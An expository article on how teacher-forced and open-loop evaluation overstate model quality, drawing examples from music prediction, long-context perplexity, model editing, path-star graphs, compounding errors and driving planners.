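With likelihoods, the skill score depends heavily on how the evaluator turns "repeat the last frame" into probabilities. At 10 milliseconds, Ycart's LSTM has a cross-entropy of 0.892 and the repeat baseline has 1.25, which gives a skill of 29 percent. Against the better-calibrated copying model estimated earlier, which has a cross-entropy of about 1.04, the skill drops to 14 percent. A fair baseline should therefore use a holding probability fitted to the training data.

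Skill scores don't fully remove the effect of the time grid either. In the made-up melody, the five-candidate model's skill against the holding model falls from 43 percent at two frames a second to 24 percent at 100, because both models share the uncertainty about timing, which makes up more of the loss on finer grids. If the evaluator computes skill only on the part of the loss that comes from the choice of pitch, it is 59 percent on all three grids.

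### Predicting further ahead

Copying works well because the next frame is close in time. An evaluator can instead give the model the true history up to one moment and ask it to predict what will be sounding a second later. For the melody, this is how often repeating the current pitch would be right if all the other pitches are equally likely at each change.

| Frames per second | Repeat baseline, next frame | Repeat baseline, one second ahead |
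|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 26% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

Scoring predictions a fixed number of seconds ahead removes most of copying's advantage, and a finer time grid restores very little of it. The horizon has to be set in seconds rather than frames, because ten frames span five seconds on the coarsest grid and a tenth of a second on the finest.

The evaluator should score the model's probability for the distant frame alone, whichever frames come in between. Scoring the next second as a block would not help, because by the chain rule the block's NLL is the sum of the next-frame NLLs, which the evaluator already has. A next-frame model doesn't output the distant frame's probability directly. To estimate it, the evaluator has to let the model generate many short continuations and average the probability it gives the true frame after each one, so the method involves a little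 free running.

It also loses some information, because a model could give good probabilities for each distant frame separately and still combine them into a tune that makes no sense. Statistical tests need care too, because forecasts made at neighbouring moments overlap. At ten frames a second, two consecutive one-second forecasts share nine of their ten frames. Lerch and colleagues describe tests for forecasts several steps ahead that allow for this overlap when estimating the uncertainty in the average difference between two forecasters.

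### Key tokens in long texts

Language models have a similar problem with long documents. Most tokens are easy to predict from the few sentences before them, so a model can have low perplexity on a long report without using anything from its early pages. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, found almost no correlation between models' perplexity on long government reports and their scores on LongBench, a set of tasks that require reading long texts.

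The explanation starts from a test in which a model has to find a number in a long document. Most of the answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number requires the document. The models' perplexity on the number correlated closely with their accuracy, while their perplexity on the other words of the answer hardly did.

The important tokens in ordinary text aren't marked, so Fang and colleagues used a strong reference model to find them. The model predicts each true token twice, once with all the text before it and once with only the most recent part. A key token is one that is much more probable with the full text than with the recent part, and reasonably probable with the full text. The second condition excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text. In the number-finding test, the two conditions together separated the answer tokens from the rest with 98.2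 percent accuracy, compared with 85.6 percent for the first condition alone.

In the government reports, fewer than 10 percent of tokens depended strongly on distant text. LongPPL, which measures perplexity only on these key tokens, had a correlation of −0.96 with LongBench scores. The correlation is negative because lower perplexity is better.

LongPPL is still open to the forecaster's dilemma, because the choice of key tokens depends on which token actually came next. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets both thresholds at 2 nats, so a key token must have a probability of at least 0.135 with the full text, and at least 7.4 times its probability with only the nearby text. Suppose a name from an early chapter has a true probability of 0.6 at some point, and the reference model gives it 0.6 with the full text and 0.05 with only the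 nearby text. The token at that point counts as key if the name appears, but probably not if an ordinary word appears instead.

A model that gives the name a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 nats when LongPPL counts the token, compared with 0.51 for a model with the true probability. The overconfident model would therefore score better on LongPPL, although its expected loss over all outcomes is about 0.56 nats higher. This probably matters little when researchers compare models that were not trained to do well on LongPPL. It is a greater concern when the same selection of tokens shapes training, as in a loss proposed by Fang and colleagues that gives key tokens extra weight. In their experiments, though, that loss raised accuracy on one long-context test by up to 22 percent.

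The score might be repaired by choosing which positions to count without looking at the true token. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) measures how much the probability of each word in the vocabulary shifts when a model sees the full text instead of only the nearby part. The paper uses these shifts to help models generate better answers, but an evaluator could use them to find positions where distant text matters, then score the model on whatever token comes next.

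Recent papers mostly keep the original method of selecting key tokens and deal with practical problems, such as documents that contain few of them. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found 3,920 key tokens in 49 documents, an average of 80 each. It averages the loss over all of them before converting it to perplexity, so that a document with only a few key tokens can't dominate the result. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out texts with fewer than ten key tokens because their scores were sometimes extremely large.

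Qiao and colleagues used LongPPL to study how much a language model gains from further training on long texts. They trained models with 109 combinations of size and amount of data, and fitted a formula that predicts the logarithm of LongPPL from model size and the amounts of short and long text. The formula's average error was below 2 percent for models larger than any used in the fit. Further training also improved scores on separate long-context tests, so the gains weren't confined to the selected tokens.

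They also report ShortPPL, the perplexity on tokens that the reference model predicted better from the nearby text alone. The two measures play roughly the same role for text as transition and steady-state cross-entropy do for music.

Key tokens are useful only if the task depends on distant text. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared several measures for predicting which reasoning strategies work well on short problems. Two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

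Researchers also disagree about whether the choice of tokens is the whole problem. Fang and colleagues blamed the choice of tokens and defended the log-likelihood itself. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) agrees that averaging over many easy tokens can hide a confident mistake, but argues that perplexity is also biased towards less confident models, especially on long texts. A highly confident model that is usually right can have a worse perplexity than a less confident one that makes more mistakes.

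For speech models, *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) goes further and replaces perplexity over all tokens with a mix of likelihood-based measures and tests of what the model generates. These measures agree better with listeners' ratings. Under them, the models' relative standing changed, and the best model scored much closer to human speech.

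## What happens to language models when the true history is taken away?

A language model's score can fall sharply when it has to continue from its own output, and researchers disagree about how much of the fall comes from early mistakes causing later ones. Some of the fall has other causes, since teacher forcing also gives the model the correct answer length and, in some tasks, leaves only one hard token to predict.

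### Editing a single fact

Model editing changes one fact in a trained language model without fully retraining it. Researchers had reported near-perfect success. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six published methods on questions from three widely used question-answering datasets, keeping only those the model had answered wrongly before the edit. With Llama-2-7b-chat, the edits worked 38.5 percent of the time on average, compared with about 96 percent under the usual test.

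The new questions were not the main reason for the low scores. Three models averaged 95.6 percent on them under the usual test, but only 43.8 and 55.7 percent on two older benchmarks under the more realistic test.

In the usual test, the model receives the question worded exactly as in the edit, along with the true answer token by token. Generation stops where the true answer ends, and each matching token counts toward the score. The realistic test adds task instructions, and the model continues from its own tokens until it produces a stopping mark such as a full stop. Another language model then judges the answer as a whole.

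Yang and colleagues varied these conditions one at a time on Llama-3-8b, with 3,000 questions. Each column in the table keeps the changes to its left and adds one more. The figures are percentages.

| Editing method | Usual test | Instructions added | Model's own tokens as history | Whole answer judged | Natural stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
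| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Without the true tokens, ROME's score fell by 8 points, FT-M's by 14, WISE's by 25 and GRACE's by 38. One test question asks whom Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. If an edited model starts with the wrong first name, teacher forcing replaces it with "Horacio", and the model can still get credit for predicting "Coppola".

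Letting the model decide when to stop lowered scores even more for every method except GRACE, whose score was already close to zero. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Teacher forcing hides these failures because the model makes exactly as many predictions as the true answer has tokens. A teacher-forced test could catch some of them by treating the end of the answer as one more token to predict.

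How much of the drop comes from removing teacher forcing depends on the rest of the test. Without task instructions, switching to the model's own tokens lowered ROME's score by less than 2 points and did not lower FT-M's. Letting the output end naturally then lowered ROME's score from 95.4 to 47.8 percent and FT-M's from 100 to 20.2 percent. Given the exact wording of the edit, an edited model seems to reproduce the answer easily but have trouble ending it.

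An edit should also leave unrelated facts alone, and *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* found that teacher forcing distorts the test for this too. Before any editing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 2,000 questions. On the 67 percent where its own answer disagreed with the reference answer, its teacher-forced token accuracy was 37.6 percent. On the rest, where the model knew the fact, it was 40.6 percent. Because the score differs by only three points between known and unknown facts, it is a weak measure of whether an edit has damaged a fact the model knew.

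The study attributes this to some tokens being predictable from earlier parts of the answer. After "Massachusetts", a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Requiring every token to match didn't help, because the model phrased its answers differently and scored 0.5 percent even on facts it knew. The study instead recommends comparing the model's probabilities at the end of the question, before the evaluator reveals any of the answer, in the original and edited models.

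### A path with one hard step

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which nearly every token is as easy to predict as "Institute of Technology". In their path-star task, several chains of randomly numbered nodes branch out from a central node. The prompt lists the links in shuffled order, then names the central node and the node at the end of one branch. The model has to write the path from the centre to that end node.

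The task is easy to solve backwards from the goal, since each node on the branch has only one node before it. A model working forwards must know which branch leads to the goal before it takes the first step. After that, each node has only one onward link, so a model that sees the true previous node can look up the next one in the prompt.

Suppose there are five branches and the answer has five tokens: the centre and the four nodes of the right branch. A model that has learned only to look up onward links copies the centre from the prompt, guesses the first node with a 20 percent chance of being right, and gets the other three right under teacher forcing. Its expected accuracy per token is

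(1 + 0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 84 percent

When the model runs on its own outputs, it writes the correct path only 20 percent of the time. If the answer were 20 tokens long, its per-token accuracy given the true history would be 96 percent, but it would still write only 20 percent of paths correctly. Longer branches make the model look better than it is, just as a finer time grid does for the repeat baseline.

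Total NLL reflects the model's performance accurately here. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the five branches, its loss is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, equivalent to a 20 percent chance of writing the whole path correctly. Averaged over five tokens, the loss is 0.32 nats, or a perplexity of 1.38, which could be mistaken for near mastery.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and the recurrent model Mamba on 200,000 of these graphs. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs but new labels. The networks fitted the training data, but in new graphs they found the correct path only about as often as if they had chosen a branch at random. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the networks almost always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The researchers call this the "Clever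 Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

They think the shortcut also harms training. Once a network can look up the later nodes, it learns nothing more from predicting them, so it can learn to find the right branch only from the first node. Predicting that node correctly takes a whole chain of lookups back from the goal. A network that has learned most of the chain still gets the node wrong, so training gives no signal that it is close.

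The results of two changes to training support this account. Networks that learned to write the path backwards did far better, so they were capable of the lookups. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the true history in the answer with a meaningless token. Networks trained this way solved some of the easier graphs, but in most cases they couldn't fit even the training data.

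Later papers reproduced the failure and looked for ways around it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also got chance-level results, and found the first node hard to learn even in isolation, which fits the idea that the later nodes would have helped the model learn it. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that this kind of transformer can represent a solution, but calls it an open question whether the model can learn one through teacher forcing.

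Reported successes are not always comparable. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that some researchers generated new graphs for every training batch, which is easier than learning from a fixed set of 200,000 graphs. Two of the methods tested with new graphs did worse on the fixed set.

In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept teacher forcing but changed the training text. In some training examples, they inserted a copy of a later part of the path before the first step, between special markers. The network then had to predict, say, the third node before the first. With five branches and short paths, accuracy rose from 20 to 100 percent, even when the network wrote the path normally at test time. With 20 branches, it rose from 5 to 100 percent.

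Longer paths were harder. With two branches and paths twice as long, normal generation stayed near the 50 percent accuracy expected from guessing. When the network first wrote a later part of the path as its own subgoal, the best version reached 91 percent. Teacher forcing therefore doesn't by itself prevent a network from learning the task, but it fails when the order of the text lets the network predict most tokens without planning.

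The same thing could happen in less artificial writing. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) considers a model that must name two siblings and then their parent. The natural method is to pick the parent first and then two of its children. But under teacher forcing, the model is given the first sibling when it predicts the second, so it can learn which names go together without planning around the parent. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but haven't tested, that the same happens with stories, because an author may need to settle a backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it on the page.

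### Do mistakes compound?

On a path-star graph, one wrong choice at the start ruins the answer. A more common worry is that small mistakes add up. If a model makes an error with probability e at each step, its chance of completing n steps without one is

P(no errors) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, whatever happened before. Treating the result as the chance of success also assumes that the model can't recover from an error.

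Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps a model can complete with a given chance of success. For a 50 percent chance, that number is ln 0.5/ln(1 − e), or about 69 steps at an error rate of 1 percent and 693 at 0.1 percent. A gain of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy per step therefore lets the model complete a task about ten times longer with the same chance of success.

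The formula could be too pessimistic, because some mistakes are harmless and a model can correct others. It could also be too optimistic, because a model trained only on true histories may be more likely to make a mistake after it has already made one. When people talk about exposure bias, they usually mean this harm.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the formula fails because most errors fall on a few key tokens. With k key tokens among n, it estimates the chance of a correct text as

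P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on the rest. Concentrating the errors changes little by itself. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 tokens have an error rate of 1 percent and the others 0.001 percent. The chance of a correct text is 81 percent, and the simple formula gives the same answer if every token has the average error rate. The two-rate version becomes more hopeful only if a longer text contains few additional key tokens.

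He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of the history directly in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They gave a transformer trained on Wikipedia the first 20 words of an article, followed by either the real continuation or one the model had written. The model then wrote 20 more words. If its own text made its later writing worse, those 20 words should have been better after the real continuation, and the difference should have grown with the continuation's length.

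The difference was only about 1 percent on automatic measures of quality and diversity. It did not increase noticeably as the continuation grew from 20 to 60 words, and tests with up to 100 words gave similar results. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters scored the quality of the writing at 3.61 after 60 words of real text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's own. For consistency with the preceding text, the scores were 3.93 and 3.80.

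Shuffling the words of the real continuation lowered BLEU scores by up to about 10 percent at first, but the loss shrank as the model kept writing, which He and colleagues call "self-recovery". They acknowledge that their test measures only sensitivity to the history. A model that chose each word independently of the earlier ones would pass the test easily, even though its output would be nonsense.

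Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion. They measured how far a model's next-word probabilities were from those of a reference model that stood in for the truth. If the average error per step on real histories is ε, theory puts the total error over T steps of the model's own writing between two limits:

Tε ≤ total error ≤ T²ε

The lower limit applies if mistakes don't affect later steps. The upper limit describes the worst case, in which the error per step grows with the length of the text. Arora and colleagues had the smallest version of GPT-2 continue 50-token openings from Wikipedia up to a length of 512 tokens. The total error grew almost in proportion to the square of the length, as the upper limit does.

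The measured total was still far below the upper limit, which at 500 tokens is 500 times the lower limit. It was 39 percent above the lower limit when the model sampled from its own probabilities, and 61 percent above it when the model always chose the most likely token. Even these figures depend on the reference model, a fine-tuned GPT-2, assigning accurate probabilities to odd text that it never saw in training.

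Arora and colleagues report that the extra error grew roughly in proportion to length. If that held at every length, 39 percent at about 500 tokens would mean about 5 percent at 60, not far above the 1 to 3 percent that He and colleagues found. The two studies used different measures, so this comparison is rough, but their results seem to disagree less than their conclusions do. Earlier mistakes did make later ones worse, but the effect would be easy to miss in a short text.

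The extra error also depended on the rule for choosing tokens, and was only 25 percent when the model sampled from a slightly flattened version of its probabilities. A teacher-forced score can't show this difference because it doesn't depend on that rule. Always taking the most likely token also produced loops, including one sentence about a blockade that repeated word for word. Exposure bias may have contributed to the loops, but always taking the most likely token can cause repetition even in a perfect model, so plain sampling is the cleaner test of exposure bias.

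Arora and colleagues also found that log perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with error per step on real text, but at only 0.40 with the average error in the model's own writing. The first figure is almost guaranteed, since log perplexity equals the error per step plus a constant. The second, which comes from comparing different lengths of text, is good evidence that perplexity doesn't capture how error builds up along a text, but it doesn't establish that perplexity ranks rival models incorrectly.

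A decline in quality along a text doesn't prove that errors compound either, because some parts of a sentence are harder to translate whatever came before them. Translation systems usually do worse on the second half of a sentence. When Wu and colleagues supplied the true preceding words, the second half improved more than the first, by 2.64 BLEU points against 1.70 for English to Chinese. This fits compounding, but the second half still scored lower, at 8.55 against 9.11. Systems that wrote their translations from right to left also did better on the left half, even though they wrote it last. For translation into Japanese, the right half scored higher in both directions.

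### Longer tasks and newer models

A story can still make sense after an odd word, but a mistake in a running total carries over into later totals. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to the total so far. The task requires no planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. Without written reasoning, though, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

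The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when the history was completely correct, which they attribute to the length of the text. It fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect they call "self-conditioning" and also found in larger models.

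Giving the model a completely correct history amounts to teacher forcing, one turn at a time. A test that used only correct histories would have detected the effect of length but missed the effect of earlier mistakes. Self-conditioning may be partly a result of good prediction. Models learn to predict what usually comes next, and in ordinary text, a page with several wrong sums is more likely to contain another.

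*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for errors that feed on each other. If each expected earlier error adds c to the chance of failure, the failure rate at step t is approximately

q(t) ≈ q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

where q is the rate at the first step. With q at 0.1 percent and c at 0.05, the rate reaches about 1.1 percent by step 50. The formula is only a guide to intuition, since the paper doesn't fit c to data.

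Models that write out their reasoning before answering largely avoided self-conditioning. In a test that gave the whole task in a single turn, GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. Newer models have since overtaken these two from 2025. The type of step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models could keep a simple written counter where they had failed to keep a running sum, probably because each step of the counter only added one.

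*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) inserted identical errors at different points in chains of reasoning and found that late errors harmed the final answer much more than early ones. Compounding suggests the opposite, because early errors have the most time to spread. A model may have more chance to correct an early error before it answers.

However, reasoning has not made the error rate constant. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, each comparing a task with a version that had twice as many steps. In all four, the models did worse on the first steps of the longer version, even though these steps were the same in both. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause, and accounted for about half of the effect on one of the models. A short test can therefore overstate accuracy on a long task even before the model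 has made any mistakes.

Success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show whether errors compound. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents working on software tasks fail at a constant rate throughout a task. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 80 percent length was only a sixth to a quarter of the 50 percent length. Later analyses interpreted results like this to mean that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

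Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks have a failure rate of 1 percent per step and the other half have a rate of 10 percent. The average rate is 5.5 percent at the first step. After 20 steps, most of the surviving attempts are on easy tasks, and the average has dropped to 2.2 percent, although the rate within each task never changed. The failure rate within a task could even be rising while the average falls. To find out, researchers would need to run the same tasks repeatedly and check the steps along the way.

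### Training on something other than the true history

If a model does badly after its own mistakes, one remedy is to include some of them in its training inputs. Scheduled sampling does this by replacing some of the true tokens with tokens the model predicted. One difficulty is that the target doesn't change. If the true text is "two cats" and the model predicted "a" instead of "two", the model is still trained to predict "cats" after "a".

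*Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) makes a smaller change. The model first reads the true text in one pass and predicts every token. Training then replaces each token of the answer with a blend of the true token and the model's predictions, weighted by their probabilities. Tokens can be averaged this way because a language model represents them as lists of numbers. The balance between truth and prediction varies at random during training.

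The method raised accuracy by 2.1 to 4.1 points across seven models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with the models writing out their own reasoning and answers. On Gemma2-2B, ordinary teacher forcing reached 44.7 percent, scheduled sampling 46.4, and the best version of the new method 49.3. Adding random noise to the tokens reached at most 45.6, so the content of the model's predictions seems to matter.

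The gain is not clear evidence that compounding errors had been hurting the models' accuracy. Each prediction in the blend still comes from the true history, so the model is never trained on a long run of its own mistakes. When Fahes and colleagues built the predictions from the model's own earlier predictions, accuracy fell once they did this for more than a few steps. They suspect that fine-tuning works best when it stays close to the teacher forcing used in the model's original training. The method also lengthens each training step by 42 percent, and they have tried it only on mathematics, with models of up to 9 billion parameters.

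## Does the same thing happen in driving, video prediction and computer-use agents?

Yes, and these fields have other names for the two kinds of evaluation. Open-loop testing shows a system a recording of an expert, such as a human driver, and scores how well the system predicts the expert's next action. The recording then continues unchanged, regardless of the prediction. Closed-loop testing puts the system in control, so each action changes what it sees next.

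In closed-loop testing, unlike free-running text generation, the world supplies the next observation. A car that drifts left still gets a real image of the road, but from too far left. *Next Forcing* argues that teacher forcing therefore suits robots, since real camera images replace the model's generated ones after each action. But training still only partly matches deployment, because the images in a recording result from the expert's actions rather than the robot's own.

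### Planning a path without cameras

The nuScenes dataset contains about 1,000 driving scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. In the usual open-loop test, a planner predicts the car's path over the next three seconds, and the evaluator measures the L2 error, which is the average distance between the predicted path and the path the human driver took.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a small network that received 21 numbers and no camera images. The numbers described the car's recent path, velocity and acceleration, along with a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network's average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD-Base, the best camera-based planner in the comparison. It had slightly more collisions (0.19 percent against 0.14), a difference of only two or three of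 the 4,819 samples.

The command reveals part of the answer, because it depends on whether the human driver moves more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds. Even without the command, the network's error was 0.35 metres. Zhai and colleagues called their model an "impractical toy" that could not drive a real car.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected to using the recent path as an input because a human driver had produced it. They removed it and compared the smaller model, Ego-MLP, with two camera-based planners. They also tested a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed, the driving equivalent of the repeat baseline.

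| Planner | Cameras | Car's own motion | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD-Base | Yes | No | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD-Base | Yes | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |

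Going straight has a lower L2 error than both camera-based planners when they aren't given the car's own motion. Its error is 36 percent lower than UniAD's one second ahead and 10 percent lower three seconds ahead, so its advantage shrinks as the predictions reach further ahead, as it does for a held note.

The rule does well because the car is driving straight in 73.9 percent of the data. Turns, like the transition frames in music, are too rare to affect the average much. When Li and colleagues trained their own simple planner to recognise the road map as well, its collision rate fell from 2.25 to 0.78 percent on turns but rose from 0.40 to 0.91 percent on straight roads, so the overall rate got worse.

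They also blanked out every camera image given to VAD-Base. Its ability to detect objects fell to zero, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed it was given as input raised the error to 3.19 metres. Li and colleagues describe the planning as largely unaffected by the blank images, which is fair for the L2 error but less so for safety. Collisions rose from 0.33 to 0.54 percent and road-edge crossings from 2.47 to 3.71 percent, so the planner had been making some use of the camera images.

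The last column of the table shows the road-edge rate, a measure the researchers introduced, which separates the planners better. Ego-MLP crosses the road edge more often than UniAD or VAD-Base with the same motion data, and the straight-ahead rule crosses it much more often. But this measure also has a trivial solution. When the researchers set VAD-Base's speed input to zero, it planned to stay almost still, and its road-edge rate fell to 1.23 percent, lower than any in the table.

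### When the better forecaster is the worse driver

None of these planners had to drive during testing. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports both open-loop and closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's eight-second forecast follows the human driver's path. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives for 15 seconds and the simulator checks for collisions, progress, comfort and rule-breaking. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

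| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, with traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 42 | 92 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 38 | 77 |

The rankings are nearly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.77 across these six planners. The best forecaster, PDM-Open, is a small network whose only inputs are the car's own motion and the centre line of its route. IDM, a set of rules from 2000 for following the car ahead at a safe distance, drove better than every learned planner.

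The reversal arises partly because the planner receives the human driver's past motion in the open-loop test but its own in the closed-loop test. A version of PDM-Open given only the car's current state scored 69 in the open loop and 51 in the closed loop. Adding two seconds of past motion raised the open-loop score to 72 and lowered the closed-loop score to 38. In one illustrated example, PDM-Open extrapolates its own errors after half a second and eventually leaves the road.

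The rest comes from what the scores measure. In the same example, IDM stayed safely on the road but chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score but not its closed-loop one. Dauner and colleagues isolated this effect with a hybrid planner, which uses a network to correct PDM-Closed's forecast only beyond the first two seconds, a part the simulator's controller never uses. The correction doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove.

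The closed-loop score has weaknesses too. PDM-Closed chooses among 15 possible plans using a formula much like nuPlan's own scoring, which probably raises its score. Replaying the human driver's path scored only 80 with reacting traffic, partly because the simulated controller drifts off the path. The simulated traffic also behaves unrealistically, so a planner that beats this replay isn't necessarily a better driver than a person.

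### What newer driving benchmarks score

Since then, benchmark designers have changed both what they score and who is in control. NAVSIM keeps the recorded starting point and asks for a single four-second plan. It then plays the plan out in a simplified simulation and scores what happens, without measuring the distance from the human path. Its main score is

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress)/12

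where each part runs from 0 to 1. A car that never moved would still get 7/12, or 58 percent, if nothing came close to hitting it. The camera-based UniAD scores 83.4 percent, so the useful range is narrower than it looks.

Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop test in which the planner drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Its score for each route is the share it completes, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

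*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results to test whether either kind of open-loop score predicts how well planners drive on Bench2Drive. L2 error did not predict this well. A good predictor would have a rank correlation close to −1, because lower error is better, but the paper reports −0.36 across seven planners, and recomputing it from the scores in the paper gives only −0.14. NAVSIM's score had a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners.

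If that figure holds up, much of the old disagreement came from measuring distance to the human path, and less from giving the planner a true history. But the figure is based on only eight planners, and the scores come from different papers that may have used different versions of a model. The collision part of the NAVSIM score had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress, perhaps because all eight planners avoided nearly every collision in NAVSIM.

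The two benchmarks also rank individual planners differently. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight and ranked third on NAVSIM, but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower rank there to penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the version of Bench2Drive behind these scores reports slow driving separately. They also cite Waymo research that found open-loop loss tracks closed-loop failures as one family of models grows, but not across different designs. An open-loop score may therefore be more reliable for tuning one system than for choosing between several.

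Newer tests combine the two approaches. *DriveE2E* (2025) replays recorded traffic but generates camera images from the tested car's own position. The second version of NAVSIM, which OpenDriveLab used for a 2025 competition, adds traffic that reacts and synthetic views from places the human driver never went.

A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends reporting at least one score on recorded data and one from a reactive simulator. Simulator scores also need checking, because *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that flaws in Bench2Drive's protocol had distorted its comfort scores. Earlier evaluations had suggested that better driving meant a rougher ride, but *Comfortably Stuck* found no detectable trade-off after correcting the measurements and comparing models at the same speed.

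### Learning to repeat the last action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver waiting at a red light. The driver brakes at every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates at every frame, so a policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once. With 30 seconds of waiting and 30 seconds of driving, at ten frames a second, the policy gets 99.8 percent of the actions right. If it controlled the car, though, it would keep repeating its own braking and the car would never move.

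In the copycat problem, a policy learns to repeat the expert's previous action. This can happen when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the previous action from its input, for instance by comparing the last two camera images. Validation loss doesn't reveal the problem, because held-out demonstrations also contain the expert's previous action. Copying works just as well on these new recordings, so the policy hasn't overfitted. Copying fails only when the policy is in control and the previous action is its own.

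The difference would change the likelihood only slightly. Suppose a calibrated copycat gives a change of action a probability of 1/300 at every frame of the wait. It loses about 6.7 nats at each red light compared with a policy that reads the light perfectly, or only 0.022 nats per frame. If it sampled its actions, it would start driving after 30 seconds on average, whatever colour the light was.

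Wen and colleagues tested whether imitation policies for six simulated robots copied previous actions. They hid the robots' velocities, so a policy needed at least two frames to tell how its robot was moving. They trained a second network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions. For all six robots, the imitating policy was more predictable than the expert it had learned from. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Some policies for another robot, a running "half-cheetah", never got it to start moving.

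The remedy was to remove information about the previous action during training, except for what the next action also reveals. The hopping robot's policy became much worse at predicting the expert, with its error on held-out demonstrations rising from 0.00089 to 0.0095, but its average reward rose from 293 to 683. Anyone choosing between the two policies by validation loss would have picked the one with less than half the reward. Adding a limit on how much information the policy could use raised the reward to 1,086, still short of the expert's 1,780.

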